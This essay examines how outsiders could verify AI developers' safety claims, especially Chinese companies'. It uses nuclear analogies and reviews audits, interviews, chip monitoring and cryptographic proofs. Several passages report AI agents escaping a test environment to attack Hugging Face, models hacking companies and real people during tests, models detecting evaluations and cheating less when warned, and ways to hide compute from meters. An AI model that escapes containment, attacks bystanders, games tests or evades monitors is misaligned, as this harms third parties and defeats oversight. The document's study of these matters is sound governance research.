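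Reviewers can also use outside evidence to decide where to look. After the ruthenium release, Europe's regulators needed only a few days of measurements at one site, Mayak, and some conversations with its engineers, not a general tour of Russia's nuclear industry. When a host refuses such a narrow request, outsiders can reasonably become more suspicious, because an innocent host could clear itself by agreeing. But a refusal is not proof. Mayak has a long military history, and Russia might have kept foreigners out even if the ruthenium had come from somewhere else.

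Each source also has its own bias. A supplier may stay quiet to protect a contract, as EDF did for eight months, or use alarming language to get a permit. Leaked documents reach the public without their context, and reporters may misread them. Relying on several sources with different motives is safer. The ruthenium researchers could do this when weather models, the age of the fuel and the physics experiment all pointed to the same plant.

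### What a closed state adds

Tokyo Electric deceived inspectors for more than a decade in a country with free elections and a free press, so long cover-ups can also happen in open political systems. Even in Japan, the decisive evidence came from a foreign supplier's former employee, and the regulator treated him badly. Japan and China differed more in what happened afterward. Japanese newspapers could pursue the story, a governor could defy the company, and executives lost their jobs. After the MU5735 crash, Chinese officials censored reports and discussion, and families who wanted an explanation had no independent court that could order the government to publish one.

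Potential whistleblowers also face much greater danger. Nadezhda Kutepova ran an organisation in Ozersk, the closed city beside Mayak, that helped people harmed by radiation claim their rights in court. In 2015 the Russian government labelled it a "foreign agent" and state television accused her of industrial espionage. She fled to France that summer. When the ruthenium cloud appeared two years later, someone in Ozersk may well have known what caused it, but they had recently seen how a local critic of the plant could be treated.

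An agency in a closed state may still publish information that embarrasses other officials, as the Russian weather service did with its readings. But the service was rebuked, which probably made other agencies more cautious, and no Russian newspaper or court could force Mayak to open its records.

Openness in other countries has mostly exposed the failures that domestic institutions could not. The flight data were released under an American information law, and an American news network published the Taishan letters. This protection could weaken as closed states rely less on foreign technology. China now builds mostly its own reactors, such as the Hualong One, which have no French co-owner to write to Washington. It also makes its own airliner, the C919. If one crashed in China, American investigators would probably still have a role because an American-French company makes the engines, but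 they would have a weaker claim to the recorder than they did with a Boeing.

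## What a reviewer of AI safety practice would need to check

Reviewers would need an AI company to make specific, checkable claims about everything they examine. They could not check a statement that the company takes safety seriously. If the company says that it tested whether a particular model could help with cyberattacks before releasing it, they can ask for the dated results and perhaps run the tests again.

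### Seven practices and the evidence for them

| Practice | A claim that reviewers could check | Evidence | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company decided before testing which results would trigger which safeguards, and then followed its own rules | Dated versions of the framework, test results, records of the decision | The published text and some confidential records |
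| Tests for dangerous capabilities | The company tested the version it released, before release, and tried hard to bring out dangerous abilities | Test plans, dated results, repeat tests by outsiders | Confidential results; use of the model, or its weights for thorough tests |
| Safeguards on released models | The model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, and the company notices repeated attempts | Attacks by outside testers, records of blocked accounts | An ordinary account for the attacks; confidential records for the rest |
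| Security of weights | Few people can copy the weights, and the company would detect an attempt | Access lists, logs, results of mock break-ins | A site visit and records that could help a thief |
| Controls on internal models | Monitoring covers models that staff use or test inside the company, and someone acts on the alerts | Logs, a list of exceptions, interviews with engineers | Intrusive access, because the records reveal unreleased research |
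| Incident reporting | Staff report serious failures, and the company informs the authorities and fixes the cause | The incident log, compared with staff accounts and reports from outsiders | Confidential records and private interviews |
| Power to stop a release | Someone outside the product team can delay a launch and has done so | Written rules, minutes, a past case | Confidential minutes and interviews with both sides |

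None of this requires the reviewer to take away a copy of the weights. But a list of the people who can access them, or of the weaknesses found in a mock break-in, would be almost as useful to a spy as the weights themselves.

A reviewer would need to talk to people as well as read documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks giving auditors a million documents is no more useful than giving them nothing. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Similarly, the IAEA team in Beijing learned about overlapping inspections only by visiting a company that had to deal with them.

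A reviewer would need to check whether anyone can stop a release in practice. A rule that gives the head of safety a veto is weak evidence if nobody has ever used it. A launch that the company delayed to its own disadvantage would be much better evidence, just as a refused licence would be good evidence of a nuclear regulator's power.

### What the Chinese government requires

Developers in China must pass a security evaluation and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the public, according to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. Foreign reviewers would therefore meet companies used to submitting models for testing.

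Much of this testing concerns politics. The rules require chatbots to "uphold core socialist values", and Sheehan writes that the early regulations aimed to protect the state's control of information. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after talks around the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, concluded that the authorities still focus on content far more than on catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. So a company could have extensive official test results that don't cover biological weapons.

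Official guidance now covers more of these dangers. In September 2026 a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which deals with models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or escape from an isolated environment. But according to SecurityLab, a Russian technology news site, it sets no binding thresholds for the most powerful models, and developers still have no legal duty to test for dangerous capabilities. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, said in an interview that the rules do not require regular red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. According to the summary of the interview in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

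Other rules would give reviewers a starting point. Measures issued in April 2026 require companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects in advance, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety. A reviewer could ask such a committee to name a project it had stopped. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that China's guidelines for responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, citing a 2025 report on AI safety in China, describes enforcement as coming in campaigns and remaining "selective and uneven".

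The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed institute, tests models from companies that sign up. In July 2025 it released ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai). It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". CAICT also found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

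CAICT, a state institute, publishes bad results about Chinese companies, which is encouraging, but ChinAI reports that it has left out the names in most of them. In one case, a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to manipulate it. If CAICT told the developer, the developer could fix the model, but a foreign government does not know which model to worry about.

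### What Chinese companies promise and publish

Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, China Daily reports. DeepSeek was missing from the second round in 2025. That year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the pledges it signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which included publishing a safety framework. Compliance in other countries was patchy too. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab did better than the companies, publishing both a strategy for reducing risks and results of its tests for frontier dangers.

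The best figures on disclosure come from SemiAnalysis, an American research firm that examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SecurityLab adds that results for another 16 models came out after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Of the nine sets available at launch, only three covered cyberattacks or biological risks.

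These figures probably make the companies look worse than they are. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and many of the 857 releases were presumably small or early models that posed little danger. But 93 per cent of the reasoning models, which are more recent and more capable, also came without published results, so age doesn't explain everything. A 42-day delay matters a great deal if the company has released the weights, because it can't take them back if a test goes badly.

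Several companies disclosed more in autumn 2026. Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for its Hy4 model. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in a system card. The card was not ready at launch, but Tencent (2026) said on 4 November that the card and the weights would follow within days, so outsiders could read it at about the time they could download the model.

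Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek hired an outside evaluator to judge whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro system, and that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model suits open releases better than teaching the model to refuse, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

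Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 and then released them in stages after security reviews. A researcher at Concordia AI thought this was the first time a Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). A reviewer could use this case to check whether anyone has the power to stop a release, but would still need to find out who made the decision and whether anyone had argued against it. Z.ai also described systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. These protect users of Z.ai's own service, but anyone who runs the downloaded weights can leave them out.

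Almost all of these disclosures concern tests, safeguards and release decisions. Outsiders learn very little from them about how the companies guard unreleased weights, what their staff do with internal models, or how many serious incidents they have had. Asia Society found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. If so, they may keep few records on subjects the government does not ask about. Some of Asia Society's interviewees blamed American chip restrictions for leaving companies too little computing power for safety tests. This is plausible, but Chinese companies have an interest in getting the restrictions lifted.

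### American companies by the same yardstick

The leading American companies publish safety evaluations before releasing their models, and their safeguards have done better in comparable tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked a DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* reports that the model complied with every request, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CAISI is part of a rival government, but other testers can repeat its tests.

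Controls on internal models have been much weaker. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's models also hacked three companies during tests, which ran without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions.

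Testers sometimes have good reason to switch safeguards off, because they cannot find out what a model can do if it refuses every dangerous request. But the company then has to contain the model in some other way, and a reviewer should ask how. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, said more broadly that published evaluations may not have been representative of how companies use their models. A reviewer would not have learned this from the system cards alone.

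The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face partly because the victim was an independent company that could report it. The recent Chinese disclosures include no comparable incident, but that doesn't show that Chinese companies control their internal models better. They may have had fewer such incidents, or outsiders may not have heard about them.

A Chinese official would also struggle to find out how the American government tests models. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified evaluation process focused on cyberattacks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this process as voluntary, contested and incomplete. China's government is stricter in that it requires registration and testing, although not for the dangers that worry foreigners most.

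### No agreed standard

An OSART team can compare a plant with the IAEA's safety standards, and ICAO's auditors work from hundreds of fixed questions. Krywko reports that AI has no accepted standard even for what a rigorous audit involves. If a reviewer told Moonshot that its tests for biological risks were too easy, Moonshot could reply that this was just the reviewer's opinion.

Chinese and foreign experts may not mean the same thing by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and in official use it includes the security of the political system. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines standards that China's internet regulator released that March, and argues that some of what the Chinese state calls safe is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A model that refuses to discuss a forbidden political subject might pass a Chinese safety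 test but get a lower score from a foreign reviewer.

Reviewers could avoid part of this dispute by holding each company to its own safety framework. Whether Tencent did what it had promised, for example, is a factual question. But a company with a vague or undemanding framework would then find it easier to get a good report than one that had set itself strict limits.

The tests themselves are also less reliable than a pressure gauge. Nuclear reviewers have to allow for staff who behave better in front of visitors, but the reactor runs the same way whoever is watching. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that AI models given the same task changed their behaviour according to who they were told the user was, and tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. The effect was small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that newer models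 no longer show in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user.

### Models that change within months

WANO reviews a nuclear plant every four years, and much of the equipment will still be there at the next review. The nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count each released about 17 models a year on average. If a review team came back after two years, as OSART follow-up teams usually do, the average company would have released more than 30 models since the first visit.

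Risks can also change quickly between visits. In May 2026 Concordia AI, which runs its own tests of frontier models, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August the headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, was "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". Concordia had launched a new version of its testing platform in July, so a change of method may explain part of the jump. A report based on a visit in May could still have been badly out of date by the end of the summer.

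Reviewers would therefore do better to study habits that should outlast a single release, such as whether testers get enough time before a launch and whether managers listen to them. A review of one model shouldn't be treated as a verdict on the company. These habits change too. The archive also mentions a new safety department at ByteDance, and the national framework went from version 2.0 in 2025 to 3.0 a year later. But a follow-up team could learn something useful by asking whether the company had handled its last five releases the way it described to the first team.

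### Reviewers from rival companies and countries

AI companies compete for many of the same customers, whereas a French plant manager who reviews a Chinese reactor isn't competing with it for any. The two governments that matter most also regard AI as central to their rivalry. Chiodo says an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and many of the people with those skills work for competitors.

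*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four dangers in such work. Cooperation may advance AI capabilities everywhere, help one rival catch up with the other, expose sensitive information, or allow deliberate harm, such as hiding a back door in shared infrastructure. Testing whether an AI system can help with chemical or biological weapons is especially delicate because it can involve national security secrets. Sheehan adds that knowing how to test for a new ability can be close to knowing how to build it.

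Recent disputes have made the United States and China more suspicious of each other. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Americans argued over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, or trained their own models on the American models' output, and the US Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) says that a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Alibaba would hardly invite an Anthropic engineer to inspect how it protects its weights. It might accept reviewers from friendlier countries, as Russia did at Novovoronezh, but Washington would then have less reason to believe them.

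One advantage of rivals as reviewers is that they are hard to impress. Sheehan argues that a serious technical conversation often makes clear whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. A foreign government can learn something about a developer's competence this way but, as Sheehan accepts, much less about what the developer does when a deadline is near.

### Models that anyone can download

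Outsiders can test some Chinese AI models without asking permission, which gives them a source of evidence they never had about Chinese reactors. At least seven Chinese developers release capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), and anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. CAISI has published five reports on such models since January 2025. American and British evaluators jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it roughly equal to the best American models of six months earlier, Lawfare reports. A Shanghai safety lab examined five open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, according to Thorbecke.

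Testers who have a model's weights can do more than customers with an account. They can retrain the model to see how easily its refusals disappear, and they can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't watch the test or secretly change the model during it. Like the air filters that caught the ruthenium from the Urals, downloaded weights are evidence that the host no longer controls. Testers can also examine them before anything has gone badly wrong, although by then the weights are public and the developer cannot withdraw them.

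A downloaded model reveals little about how its developer works. If the model readily helps with hacking, the developer may have skipped the tests for this, or may have run them and released the model anyway. A reviewer would treat these as different failures. The reviewer also cannot learn from the weights how the developer protects its unreleased models, whether its staff report incidents, or who approved the release.

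The most capable models may not be available. Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a possible future in which China's strongest model stays inside laboratories and ministries and foreigners hear only rumours of it. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that companies have released weights largely because doing so brought them attention, investors and talent, and because they lacked the chips to serve every user themselves. Companies could stop if those reasons weakened or the government objected.

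According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly even by barring public releases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* forecasts that China may sort such models into tiers by risk.

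On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers use a model on the developer's computers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Concordia AI told its readers that the controls would not end open-weight releases.

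The effect on outside testing would depend on which models the final list covers. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that it would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering software vulnerabilities. Models with strong hacking abilities are among those that foreign governments most want to examine, so keeping their weights at home could reduce a real danger while also denying those governments the best evidence about it.

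Testers could still use the API to try dangerous requests and count the refusals. But they could not retrain the model, and the developer could see their questions, close their accounts or give them a safer version than other customers get. Sending an unreleased model to a foreign laboratory for evaluation might also require an export licence, which would give the Chinese government a say over which outsiders could test it.

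## Ways to check AI safety claims without intrusive access

A company that will never give foreigners its weights can still let them check many of its safety claims. Reviewers could test a released model, read dated records, watch a test on the company's own machines, question its staff or read the meters in its data centre. The table lists the methods roughly from least to most intrusive. Cryptographic proofs reveal very little, but they come last because the company has to build them into its own systems.

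| Method | What the reviewer learns | What stays secret | Maturity | How a host could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of a released model | How the model answers dangerous requests | Training data, code and unreleased models | Routine | Send testers a safer version, or keep the risky model private |
| Review of documents and safety arguments | What the company tested, decided and recorded | Weights and code | Usable now | Leave records out or write them afterwards |
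| Supervised tests on the premises | How an unreleased model does on the reviewer's questions | The weights, which never leave the building | Feasible now with some trust | Load a different model |
| Interviews and protected whistleblowing | What staff saw, and whether it fits the company's claims | Anything outside the agreed questions | Usable now, with unclear reliability | Confine the secret to a few loyal people |
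| Records from chips and data centres | How much computing took place, and of what type | Model, data and code, if trusted machines do the analysis | Small pilots | Use hidden chips or tamper with equipment |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a stated program ran on a stated model | The model and its data | Limited to fairly small computations | Prove something true but unimportant |

### Testing a released model

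The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, on more than 30 frontier systems. Such tests don't require the developer to reveal anything that its customers can't already see.

The method has gaps, some of which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies. It misses models that a company or an army uses privately. A dishonest developer might recognise testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them a safer model, though this is harder if the testers use ordinary customer accounts and impossible if they run downloaded weights. If a model helps with something dangerous, the test can't show whether the developer built poor safeguards or somebody later removed good ones.

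Testing also carries risks. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it was able to resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a foreign laboratory asked a Chinese company for an unreleased model, the company could fairly ask whether the laboratory could contain it.

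### Documents and safety arguments

Some developers write a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. A reviewer can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion and compare the safety case with dated test results, minutes and incident logs. The developer does not hand over its weights or code, and can require reviewers to read the most sensitive documents in its offices.

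Preparing records for outsiders can help a company find problems it has missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins by its models, which it disclosed in July 2026. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, the company found a set that its search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

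Anthropic found the fourth incident because an outside review was coming, so the review improved its practice before METR had read anything. The search is weaker as proof, since Anthropic ran it, partly with its own model, and judged for itself which cases were serious. No review team could read 481 million transcripts, so reviewers of a large developer would also have to rely on automated searches, but they should at least choose a random sample themselves.

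Companies can rule out backdating with little effort. When a company finishes a test, it computes a hash of the results, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and gives the hash to an outsider. A reviewer who sees the file years later can compute the hash again and confirm that nobody has changed it. But a file that was false from the start will also pass, and the company can leave out a test that it never registered.

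Tamper-evident records have support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong argues for tests that third parties can repeat and records that the developer does not hold alone. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise warns that companies' self-reports cannot replace outside verification, and says that rules in China, the United States and the European Union rely partly on such reports.

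### Supervised tests on the developer's premises

To test an unreleased model, reviewers would probably have to go to the developer. They could bring their own questions, watch engineers load the model and take away only the scores. Baker and colleagues describe a similar practice in nuclear inspection, where IAEA inspectors check the logs of their monitoring devices on site while the facility's owner supervises.

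Both sides have secrets to protect in such a test. A good set of questions about biological weapons is itself sensitive, and a developer that has seen it could train its next model to do well on it. Reviewers would need new questions for every visit, or a machine that let neither side read the other's material. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that both governments have inspected and that can run computations without exposing either side's secrets.

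The simplest way to cheat is to load a different model from the one the company uses. If the model is also on sale, reviewers can put the same questions to both copies and compare the answers. Language models often answer the same question differently each time, but Baker and colleagues think engineers can remove every source of variation with fairly simple methods, so that identical copies would give identical answers. This check doesn't work for a model that only the company's staff use, because there is no public copy to compare it with.

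### Models that suspect a test

Both outside tests and supervised tests rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in ordinary use. If the model can tell the two situations apart, reviewers may learn very little about its ordinary behaviour from its good behaviour in tests. Test results can then mislead them even when the developer is honest.

AI models often suspect that they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December 2026 findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found several Chinese models that detect safety tests and adjust their behaviour, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent on evaluation awareness.

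A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters much less if the model behaves the same way regardless, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task that tempted it to do so. When the instructions began with one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the figure only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and its author calls it very tentative.

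OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was about changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. So a test can make a model look better or worse than it is, and a reviewer who sees only the score won't know which.

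Developers have published little evidence of how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But the company gives almost no estimate of how those choices changed, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises with some justification. A Chinese company under review is unlikely to do better, because the leading American companies are still developing the methods.

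Bad behaviour in a test counts as evidence even if the model suspects it is being tested. After the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently assumed, for invalid reasons, that its human targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating attacks made under this assumption as important evidence of failure. A clean result deserves less weight, because an unsafe model that recognised the test could also produce it.

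Testers may also find it harder to learn whether a model suspects that it is being tested. They often read the reasoning it writes down as it works, which is also one of the main ways overseers catch misbehaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Reviewers could instead study records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but those records contain customers' conversations, which a Chinese company would be reluctant to show to foreigners.

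### Interviews and protected whistleblowing

An engineer can tell reviewers that the test team had two days for testing instead of two weeks, or that a manager asked for a more favorable summary. Large AI projects have also involved so many people that a company would struggle to keep them all quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini models.

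They describe a whistleblowing programme for places where the authorities may be watching. The company regularly sends employees to a nearby office that the outsiders have secured. Every visit lasts the same amount of time, so nobody stands out by staying to talk. Each employee reads what the company has declared about their own work, on a screen that neither side's representative can see, and can report anything false. The two sides agree on the questions beforehand, so the company can ask its staff whether the interviewers tried to learn trade secrets.

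The programme could also pay for information that somebody can confirm independently. Such rewards are well established in finance, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. None of this needs new technology, so a review team could start using it long before engineers fit sensors to a data centre.

But a secure office protects only the conversation. If a secret got out, the security services could question everyone who had known it, whether or not they had talked. People in Ozersk had already seen what could happen to a critic of Mayak. Baker and colleagues suggest asylum as one incentive, though an engineer with parents and children in Shanghai might not be able to use it. They also accept that a government might defeat the programme by confining a violation to a small group it had vetted and kept under surveillance.

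Automation will probably weaken the method further. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report a violation. Baker and colleagues raise the idea that developers could train the systems to report violations, but a company that wanted to cheat could remove the training.

Intelligence agencies can look for informants without the host's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But other countries can't easily check what an agency tells them.

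### Records from chips and data centres

Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three use security features inside AI chips, taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheating developer would have to get past all six.

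A chip with the right security features could log what it ran. This could give the most precise evidence, but inspectors would have to trust the chip's maker. American inspectors might not trust Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors might not trust Nvidia's. Taps that copy data from the cables avoid some of this problem, because inspectors from both sides can examine the taps and then check whether the copied data fits the work that the company declared. Power sensors give rougher evidence. Inspectors estimate the amount of computing from the power readings, re-run samples of the declared work on a trusted machine and check whether the totals agree.

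Power readings alone are a poor way to catch a developer determined to hide computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips to estimate how much a developer could hide. At a site with a declared capacity of 10,000 chips, a developer could hide work equal to at least 4,100 chips by matching the energy use that inspectors expected. In the worst case, inspectors could not use the readings to rule out hidden work equal to 11,600 chips, more than the whole declared site. Under the tightest restrictions the study considered, which let inspectors re-run the declared work, the amount that could be hidden fell to about 590 chips, or 6% of declared capacity. That may be tolerable in a very large data centre now, but it will matter more as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing.

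Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. The records would provide only raw evidence of how the chips were used. Inspectors would still have to check whether the company had described the work correctly and whether the work complied with the rules.

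The existing pilots are small. Amodo, a company that builds such equipment, describes its trial of cable taps on a single rack of Nvidia chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing has fitted several racks with monitoring devices, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat them and publishes its findings, including failures. Precise monitoring of every data centre could require making and installing millions of devices, one for each chip.

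Even a perfect meter in a declared data centre cannot detect work done elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the task into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared models and outputs came from the declared work, that the models have the required properties, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centre is hidden. Anyone trying to cheat will target the weakest part. Satellite images and records of chip sales can help inspectors find hidden sites, but a closed state has considerable control over construction, electricity and domestic chip sales.

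The scheme covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. It does not necessarily cover smaller projects or a company's general cybersecurity, so inspectors could account for nearly all of a developer's computing and still not know how well the developer protects its model weights.

Harack and colleagues judge that outsiders could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, including work on new monitoring hardware and the jointly inspected data centre. Their forecast deserves some confidence because they assumed difficult conditions, for example that developers could train large models across many small sites. They think states could already verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, within political limits. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years. Research done now would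 make later agreements cheaper and less risky.

Political objections could delay the use of even equipment that works. A survey of such hardware, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), explicitly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. In China those may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems, since the government would have to let foreigners inspect or even install devices in some of its most valuable buildings.

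### Cryptographic proofs

Suppose a company wants to prove that its model refused 98 out of 100 dangerous requests. It publishes a hash of the weights, which commits it to that exact model. Then it runs the requests and produces a mathematical proof that a model whose weights match the hash gave answers that an agreed scoring program counted as 98 refusals. A reviewer can check the proof without seeing the weights. Cryptographers call such a proof "zero-knowledge" because it reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

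Producing one usually takes far more computing than the original test, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models. Confidential computing needs less. The test runs in a sealed part of the chip, which signs a record of what it ran, but the reviewer has to trust the chip's maker. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's version is better suited to limited checks on a single chip than to checking the full training of a frontier model, which needs many chips working together.

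Amodo lists some claims that developers might one day prove in these or similar ways. A company could show that a data centre was only running finished models and not training new ones, that training used agreed code and data, or that the model in use had passed certain tests. The last would close an important gap by linking the test results to the model in use.

Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of some well-defined computations, but a valid proof can still mislead a reviewer. A company could prove that its model passed a very easy test. It could also run 50 tests and prove only the most flattering result, unless it had to register all of them in advance. And if the model behaved well because it recognised the test, it might still be dangerous despite the valid proof.

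### What the methods verify well and badly

Chip records, taps and proofs work best for checking physical and digital facts. With enough investment, they could establish roughly how much computing was done in a known building and which model was tested. Inspectors can already compare a released model with the tested copy, but firm limits on hidden computing will require better equipment than a power meter.

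In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November, Chinese and Western researchers examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Document reviews and interviews would presumably count as oversight, cryptography as proof, and chip records as infrastructure. The paper is cautious about how soon any of this could work, because some of the methods are immature and the authorities and companies in both countries would have to accept them. The Chinese co-authors at least make it harder for Beijing to dismiss the idea as an American demand.

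Diligence, candour and safety culture are much harder to break down into claims that a proof can check. A proof can show that a company put 500 questions about biology to a certain model, but not that the testers tried hard, because a bored team and a determined one may leave the same log. Reviewers can look for signs of effort, such as the variety of attacks or the time the testers had, but a host that knows which signs they look for can fake them.

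An experienced tester who spent a few days with the team might well notice that nobody had tried an obvious attack. Peer review is good at finding such gaps, and none of the hardware replaces it. But a foreign government would have to rely on the tester's judgement, and the host would choose whom she met.

### How much a second check adds

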